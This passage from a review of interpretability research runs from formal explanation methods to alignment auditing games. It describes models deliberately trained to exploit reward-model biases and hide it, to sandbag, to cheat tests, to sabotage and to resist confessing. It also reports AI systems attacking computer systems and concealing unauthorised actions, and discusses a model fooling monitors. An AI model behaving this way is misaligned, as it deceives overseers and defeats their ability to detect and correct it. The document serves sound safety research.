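Restricting the search to linear translations avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the assumption that the network stores the value linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which defends the approach, reports no known exception in a pretrained language model, although small networks trained on artificial tasks do have non-linear representations. The assumption seems reasonable for now, but it makes a failed match ambiguous, because the program could be wrong or the network could store its values in some other form. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes that the field still lacks a general logic for inferring formal claims about mechanisms from experimental results.

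### Matching outputs and matching mechanisms

Causal abstraction requires the tester to already have a program in mind. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) starts from the network instead and examines how to divide it into parts that people can explain separately.

They distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. By this standard, (x + y) + z and x + (y + z) are equally good explanations of the adding network, because they always give the same total. Compositional faithfulness also requires the parts to match. Each part's explanation has to be detailed enough for someone to rebuild what the part does:

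d(f, f̂) ≤ ε for every part f

where f̂ is the function rebuilt from the explanation, d measures how much the two functions differ, and ε is the error the user will accept. This excludes empty descriptions. "A mathematical function" is true of every part of a network, but nobody could rebuild a part from it.

If the explanation of each part of a network matches that part exactly, the combined explanation must match the whole network, but if the matches are only approximate, small errors can build up. In a 32-layer network where each layer's explanation inflated the signal by 1%, the final error would be about 37% (1.01³² ≈ 1.37). An approximate guarantee about each part is therefore useful only with a limit on how errors spread.

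In Gauderis and colleagues' scheme, a transcoder has to match the network one component at a time, while an attribution graph only has to match the network as a whole. So a claim that a step in the graph corresponds to a particular component needs separate evidence.

Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest faithful explanation. In their example, a classifier takes 64 numbers and identifies an animal and its colour. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each component or connection in the diagram. Describing the classifier as a single table of weights takes 2,096 bits. A diagram that connects both the animal and colour parts to the same earlier component takes 1,824 bits. The colour part does not use that component, so removing its link changes no outputs, reduces the length to 1,744 bits, and lets a person explain the two parts separately.

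A shorter description is not always easier to understand. Gauderis and colleagues treat difficulty for the reader separately from length, and prove that compression improves an explanation if their measure of length ranks descriptions in the same order as people would. This is a strong assumption, and they don't measure how difficult the descriptions are for people.

### Inputs that settle a decision

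Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, prove something narrower, about a single decision. They look for a set of pixels that fixes a network's decision whatever the other pixels do, within limits. A set S explains the label of an image x if

every x′ in Ω(x) that agrees with x on all the pixels in S gets the same label as x

where Ω(x) contains all the images in which no pixel differs from x by more than a small amount. The set is minimal if removing any pixel from it breaks the guarantee. One decision can have several minimal sets. In a three-input example, fixing the first input is enough, but so is fixing the second and third together.

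There are far too many images in Ω(x) to test, so the software calculates bounds instead. It follows the range of possible values through the network, layer by layer, and works out how far each rival label could catch up in the worst case. Suppose a network reads an image as a 7, with "1" trailing by 10 points and "9" by 20 according to the bounds. The software finds the most that a change in each pixel could help each rival:

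| Pixel | Most it can help "1" | Most it can help "9" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

FAME first frees the pixels that use up the smallest share of either lead, which are C (at most 30%) and A (at most 40%). Freeing both could cut the lead over "1" by 5 points and the lead over "9" by 11, which isn't enough to change the label. Freeing B as well could cut the lead over "1" by 12 points, more than the full 10, so B stays in the explanation.

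The calculation assumes that every freed pixel has its worst possible effect on the label at the same time. It may therefore keep B in the explanation even if B is irrelevant, but this error can only make the explanation longer than necessary, not false. Adding up the worst cases also makes it safe to free many pixels at once. Testing pixels one by one would not, because two pixels that are harmless alone can change the label together.

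Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, an earlier method that uses an exact solver. The approximate numbers of weights in this table follow from the sizes of the layers:

| Network | Weights | VeriX+ | FAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 8,000 | 280 inputs, 14 seconds | 225 inputs, 9 seconds |
| Digits, convolutional | 3,000 | 160 inputs, 57 seconds | 122 inputs, 6 seconds |
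| Traffic signs, fully connected | 31,000 | 313 inputs, 56 seconds | 333 inputs, 5 seconds |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 4,000 | 338 inputs, 185 seconds | 322 inputs, 7 seconds |

VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on ResNet-2B, a network with about 112,000 weights that classifies small photographs. A single round of FAME freed only about 6 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeating the process, with a limit on how many further pixels could vary at once, tightened the bounds and freed 476. This took an average of 32 minutes per image on an A100, a powerful graphics processor.

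Boumazouza and colleagues describe FAME as the first method of its kind to scale to large networks. That may be fair by the standards of formal proof, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about 70,000 times as many weights as ResNet-2B. Even if run time grew only in proportion to the number of weights, explaining one decision would take more than four years on the same processor. The bounds also get looser as networks get deeper, so nearly every word might have to stay fixed.

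The guarantee also covers only small changes. For the digits, a pixel could change by at most 0.05, or about 5% of the range from black to white, so the proof doesn't cover an image with the pixel blacked out. The proof doesn't show how the network reached its decision either, because the same set of pixels would guarantee the label for any network that computes the same function, even through different steps. A list of 225 pixels is a true statement about the network, but it is hard for a person to use.

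### Shorter proofs from better explanations

An earlier paper, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024), used proofs to grade explanations of a mechanism. It proved lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers that output the largest of several numbers.

The simplest way to prove how a model behaves is to run it on every input. If the input is four whole numbers between 0 and 63, that takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. Understanding the mechanism can avoid most of this work. Suppose the model pays more attention to larger numbers and copies the one that gets the most. A proof could then compare the attention for only the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of numbers.

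This approach scores an explanation on both the length of the proof and the accuracy it guarantees. If a model is right 99% of the time but the proof guarantees only 40%, the explanation leaves out something important. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding led to shorter proofs, and they used the guaranteed accuracy to measure how faithful an explanation was. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the approach can grade causal explanations from any source and directly rewards accuracy and simplicity.

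The method has made little progress beyond such models, and the proofs gave no new insight into how the models worked. The main obstacle was that a proof has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. If 100 leftover effects of size 0.01 follow no pattern, they typically add up to about 0.1, because most of them cancel, but the proof has to allow for a total of 1. This gap would grow with more layers. Gross and colleagues suggest aiming for guarantees about the typical case instead.

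### Estimating failures that no test has found

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on guarantees of this weaker kind. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, describes the programme as of June 2026. ARC aims to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in a test, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

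Ordinary testing can't measure very rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so a tester would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see the catastrophe once. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million samples in total, then multiply them.

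ARC's central conjecture is the Matching Sampling Principle. For any type of network, it holds that there is a method that uses the network's structure to estimate its average output at least as accurately as random sampling, in about the same time. The method receives the weights and an explanation of them that is roughly no longer than the weights themselves. Its error has to satisfy

average of (estimate − true value)² ≤ ε² × average variance of the output

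while taking no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network. If ε is 0.01, the method has the time of 10,000 runs and must be as accurate as 10,000 samples. An explanation could cheat by just stating the answer. To prevent this, ARC splits the input into two parts and averages the error over many random choices of the first part, so the same explanation has to work for many different questions.

The method also has to be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must never assume that unchecked inputs produce outputs similar to those of checked inputs. Suppose a network takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, which allows 1,048,576 combinations, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. The method then tries 100 combinations and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic method has to keep the estimate of 0 for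 the unchecked combinations, which gives an average of 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, until an explanation justifies expecting 1 from them too.

A model that behaved well whenever it could tell it was being tested would pass any number of tests, so ARC wants an estimate that good behaviour on tests cannot change.

A neuron's weights and the distribution of its inputs can be enough to calculate its average output without sampling. For example, suppose a neuron outputs 3x₁ + 4x₂ when that is positive and 0 otherwise, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The sum is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π) ≈ 1.99. An estimate from ten thousand random samples would typically be off by about 0.03. For larger networks, ARC uses the averages, variances and more complicated statistics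 of each layer to calculate those of the next.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that ARC's method is more efficient than sampling for wide networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to several other random problems. ARC has also started a public contest to improve its estimates.

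But random networks have learned nothing, and networks are hard to analyse because of what they learn. The 2025 account reported substantial progress on two-layer networks with a trained second layer, but no complete solution. In June 2026, the ARC researcher wrote that they did not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it in an estimate. By the same account, continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

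### Explanations that people need not read

ARC does not expect people to understand the explanations. They would be in a formal language, might be as long as the network and could be just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would use them to produce the estimate. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this research, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, one that does not require explanations to be understandable to people.

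The case for this approach is that networks probably contain structures too complex for anyone to understand fully. ARC contrasts its goal, a full account that machines can use, with the partial human understanding that nearly all other interpretability research seeks. A partial account could easily omit a rare mechanism that leads to a catastrophe. Even someone who read about every part separately could miss a dangerous plan that depends on how the parts interact. Reading the neuron descriptions for a single Gemma 3 token would also take 400 hours.

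ARC would also collect the explanation during training rather than from the finished model. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. If a structure in a model's weights were hidden this well, no efficient method could find it after training. An algorithm that ran during training could record each new structure as it formed. ARC expects this to take at most about as much computing as the training itself, which it considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

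People would no longer be able to check the explanation, and ARC does not require the estimating algorithm to verify it either. The guarantee would come from a theorem about the whole procedure and hold on average over training runs, not for each model. ARC's guarantee would be much weaker than FAME's, which holds for every image it covers, but it would apply to a far more important question.

A person would still have to trust the specification, which defines a catastrophe and describes the inputs the model will receive. Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful, and the software that detects catastrophes misses 1% of these. One output in 100,000 is then both harmful and undetected. Training could reduce the estimated rate of detected catastrophes to 10⁻¹⁸ without changing the rate of undetected ones, even if the estimate were perfectly accurate.

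A specification could be much shorter than a network, which would let people read and debate it, but this advantage may not hold in practice. ARC suggests building the detector from a group of GPT-5 models that carefully investigate each output. The specification would then contain large neural networks that nobody can read, and a more capable model might learn to fool them.

According to ARC's June account, the question of what to align a model to is the most neglected part of the programme. An answer would have to distinguish a model that makes the world better from one that only makes its user think so, for instance by tampering with the cameras. ARC hopes to do this by detecting when a good result comes about for the wrong reasons, but the researcher doubts that anyone there can yet explain how that would work.

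## Whether explanations help in safety audits

ARC's methods don't yet work on trained networks, so companies that worry about what a model might do have to investigate it with existing tools, in what they call an alignment audit. Even an explanation that leaves out most of the network can help an auditor find a real problem.

Researchers use auditing games to measure how much explanations help. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and auditors who don't know the flaw try to identify it. The first team knows the flaw, so it can check the auditors' answers.

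### A model that exploits its graders

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025, with four teams of people. The model the teams audited had learned to exploit reward models, which are networks that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. A chatbot can raise its score by catering to a reward model's mistakes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the flaw got into the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model first trained on invented documents about a study, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. These included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. An auditor might well notice an odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to an omelette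 recipe, but a team had to find the objective behind it to win.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded in the original game. But success depended heavily on access to the training data, and even the SAE used in that game had been trained on the invented Oxford documents. An SAE like that may work mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating text. In a later version of the game, AI auditors could win with such an SAE but failed with one that hadn't been trained on those documents.

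Some prompting tricks also revealed the secret. When the original researchers had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2% of samples revealed something about reward-model biases. The share was 11.4% when they had it continue a text about an assistant with strange habits.

Neither trick worked when Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. (A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw to study it.) They did find a promising feature among the 20 that were most active across prompts from the flawed model's training data, using an SAE trained only on the ordinary Llama model. The feature was active when the flawed model exploited a bias, whether by quoting a country's population or by recommending a film. In the ordinary model, however,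 it responds mainly to chemistry and technology, so its label would have been little help to an auditor. The researchers did not run a game with auditors, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team uncover the hidden objective.

### Auditors that can play again

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human players with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

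Making more attempts has limited benefit. If ten independent agents each had a 13% chance of being right, at least one would be right 75% of the time, but an auditor who doesn't know the answer would still have to recognise it among up to nine wrong ones. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning the auditing game. They had also used the same game to develop their agents, which they acknowledge may make the results unrepresentative.

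In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with NLAs, which describe activations in readable text that often contains invented details. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original game. To win, the auditor had to establish in its report that the audited model had learned that its odd habits were documented biases of reward models. This time, both the NLA and the SAE were trained only on general text, without the Oxford documents.

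| Data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable gain |
| All the training data | More wins | No reliable gain |
| Only the first stage, with the Oxford documents | No gain, because search already worked well | No reliable gain |

In a typical successful audit without access to training data, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer and got an explanation that described the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the model's habits. The NLA's output could include that idea because the NLA began as a copy of the flawed model, which was trained on the documents. This advantage is fair because a company auditing its own model could train an NLA the same way.

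The last two rows of the table also show that an auditor's assumptions can make an audit less effective. Agents that could search only the first stage of the data did better than agents that could search all of it. The agents with full access mostly searched the later stages, where they expected misbehaviour to originate.

The NLA result has some weaknesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained two thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models, although they often named individual biases. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The NLA also did not help agents find significantly more of the model's odd habits. It helped them explain a habit they had already seen, in one model with one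 planted flaw.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

*AuditBench* tests auditing tools on a wider range of flaws. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from example chats and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. The milder method used only examples of evasive answers, while the stricter one also penalised confessions. There is one model for each combination of behaviour and training methods, giving 56 in total.

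The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end, it made up to ten guesses and succeeded if at least one was correct.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | Model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | Model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
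| Prefilling with a helper | Model continues an answer whose first words are already written | 51.6% |
| Petri | Supplies transcripts from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a vector meant to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools examines the model's internals. They succeed because of the helper, a second language model that writes many varied prompts. Without it, the same techniques scored about 35%, no better than ordinary chat.

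The effect of the five tools that use a model's internals (two kinds of steering, SAEs, activation oracles and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into words) depended on how the model had learned to hide its behaviour:

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Mild | +6.7 points |
| Example chats | Mild | Less than 1 point |
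| Documents | Strict | −3.5 points |
| Example chats | Strict | −3.8 points |

A tool can lower the success rate by wasting the auditor's time. For example, under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these up instead of making useful enquiries. Most of the other tools also gave little help with the hardest group of models, which were trained on example chats and strictly trained not to confess. None of them beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

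An agent can also fail to use a relevant clue. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The agent saw SAE features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but it asked generic coding questions and never found the cheating. Models much stronger than Haiku 4.5 now exist and may make better use of such clues.

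SAEs did help with a model that was hostile to AI regulation. In one version, the auditing agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. It found the behaviour in 14 of 16 with activation oracles and in 15 of 16 by prefilling with a helper, so even here it did not need an SAE.

### When asking is enough

These comparisons depend on how much an auditor can learn by talking to the model. Several AuditBench models flattered people or promoted themselves in ordinary answers, so an internal tool could add little. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this by setting in advance how honestly each model would explain itself.

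Researchers trained 720 small Gemma models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those pieces. A third of the models learned to give their true reasons, a third learned no explanations, and a third learned to give false reasons that named only information the rule ignored. An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's decisions in new cases.

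When models gave true reasons, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. In the other two groups, gradient methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, and RelP, the method used earlier to find circuits of neurons, helped most. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that gradients picked out the information that drove the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected what was in the input.

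They also prove a limit on how much any tool can add:

0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information (in nats) that the tool provides about a decision beyond what the conversation, the model's explanation and the new input provide. The gain compares the best possible predictors with and without the tool. If I is 0.02, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points, and if I is zero, it can add nothing. A tool may therefore be useless on a candid model but valuable on a dishonest one, which auditors most need to understand. In *Pando*, though, the benefit was small even for dishonest models, and an automated search over 78 further experiments found only modest improvements.

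### Planted flaws and natural ones

The way researchers plant a flaw can change which tools look useful. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that training had damaged them. Their chat quality was 86% of the original Gemma's, and they scored only 47% of its level on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. Wang and colleagues then retrained them with a gentler method that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. The logit lens tended to become more useful in the models whose general knowledge and chat quality recovered most, so the damage may partly explain its poor results in *Pando*.

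Planting a flaw can also make an audit too easy. Training on documents about one subject can leave traces of it in a model's activations even when the model reads unrelated text, and a tool that detects those traces may find nothing in a normally trained model. To make test models more realistic, Wang and colleagues recommend blending their weights with the original ones:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × flawed weights

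The flaw is at full strength when q is 1 and disappears when q is 0. The tester looks for a value in between that preserves the behaviour without making the rest of the model strange.

Nobody knows how closely even a well-made model organism resembles a model that developed a flaw by accident. A natural flaw might involve many more parts of the network than a flaw planted by brief training. Karvonen and colleagues consider it unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones, and none of the tools in their study improved predictions of ordinary behaviour. The best evidence that such tools can help with natural flaws is that Anthropic used an NLA to help trace Claude's unprompted Russian replies to bad training data. But we can't tell from a few successful investigations how many faults the same tools missed.

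### What a clean audit is worth

People can check an audit's finding by searching the training data for the cause, or by changing the prompt and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. If the audit finds no flaws, they have nothing to check, so how far they can trust the result depends on how likely the auditor was to find a flaw if one existed.

Suppose 10% of new models have a hidden goal, and audits never raise false alarms. With a detection rate of 58%, the best in AuditBench, 4.2% of all models have a goal that the audit misses, and 90% have none. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to

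4.2 / (4.2 + 90) = 4.5%

If the detection rate is 22%, the average across tools for AuditBench's hardest models, a clean audit lowers the chance of a flaw only to 8%. Both detection rates come from tests on planted flaws. The rate for natural flaws is unknown, and if a model were good enough at hiding them, a clean audit would be almost no evidence that it had none.

Auditors have succeeded in some auditing games. Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data. In a blind test in January 2026 that also included two harmless models, auditors flagged only the three saboteur models. But the researchers had not trained these models to hide the sabotage, and models that do hide something can be much harder to catch. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team fine-tuned five models, some of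 which deliberately concealed their abilities in tests. Talking to the models was not enough to tell which ones did.

Looking inside a model doesn't remove this uncertainty. Tom McGrath of Goodfire, quoted in ZURB's *You can see inside the model now you still can't trust it*, warns that something may be present even if it doesn't show up, and that auditing needs more of a guarantee. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, doubts that researchers will ever understand enough of a model to give robust guarantees, according to *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. An SAE can't show a concept that is missing from its dictionary, and an NLA's description may leave out something the auditor needs to know.

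### Two teams change course

Partly because of doubts like these, two leading teams no longer treat complete reverse-engineering as their main aim. Nanda told Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. Disappointing results with SAEs also pushed DeepMind's team towards practical tests.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a research team that now tries to solve problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well and where its skills give it an advantage. Each project needs a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real problem that can be tested on today's models. Curiosity-driven work is still allowed, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check that the result is useful. The paper also recommends "method minimalism", which means trying prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning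 before inventing anything more complicated. AuditBench supports this advice, since its best tools were elaborate ways of prompting.

Anthropic's reasons, which Lindsey set out on December 3, 2026, have more to do with changes in the models. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to know what led to such behaviour and explain it in a way the public can follow. The team now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

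Lindsey also worries that written reasoning will become a less reliable way to monitor models as they do more of their thinking without writing it out. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, one of the simple methods on DeepMind's list will get weaker, and tools that read activations will matter more. *Pando* supports this in principle, because internal tools helped only when the models did not explain themselves honestly. However, gains of 3 to 5 points are too small for such tools to replace written reasoning.

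### The case for finishing the job

Only a fairly complete account of how a model works could show that an audit had missed nothing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically and set bounds on the errors a model could make. He also says models' opacity prevents their use in areas such as mortgage assessments, where the law requires an explanation for each decision. A tool that finds a hidden flaw 58% of the time would not meet either need.

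Another argument is that practical targets will displace the goal of understanding models. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability tools take more effort than prompting but have to compete with it on the same tasks. Research then survives only if it beats prompting, whether or not anybody learned how the model works. The post uses NLAs as an example, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and the description may be invented. This criticism is fair, but an invented description is still useful if it leads an auditor to a real fault in the training data.

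A comment on the DeepMind post makes the broader objection that people can hardly ever predict the uses of a major discovery. Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work around its applications, especially if they had considered only plans likely to succeed within ten years. But supporters of any unsuccessful research programme could say the same. The objection is a reason for some people to keep working on a complete account, but not for a company to rely on one when deciding whether to release a model.
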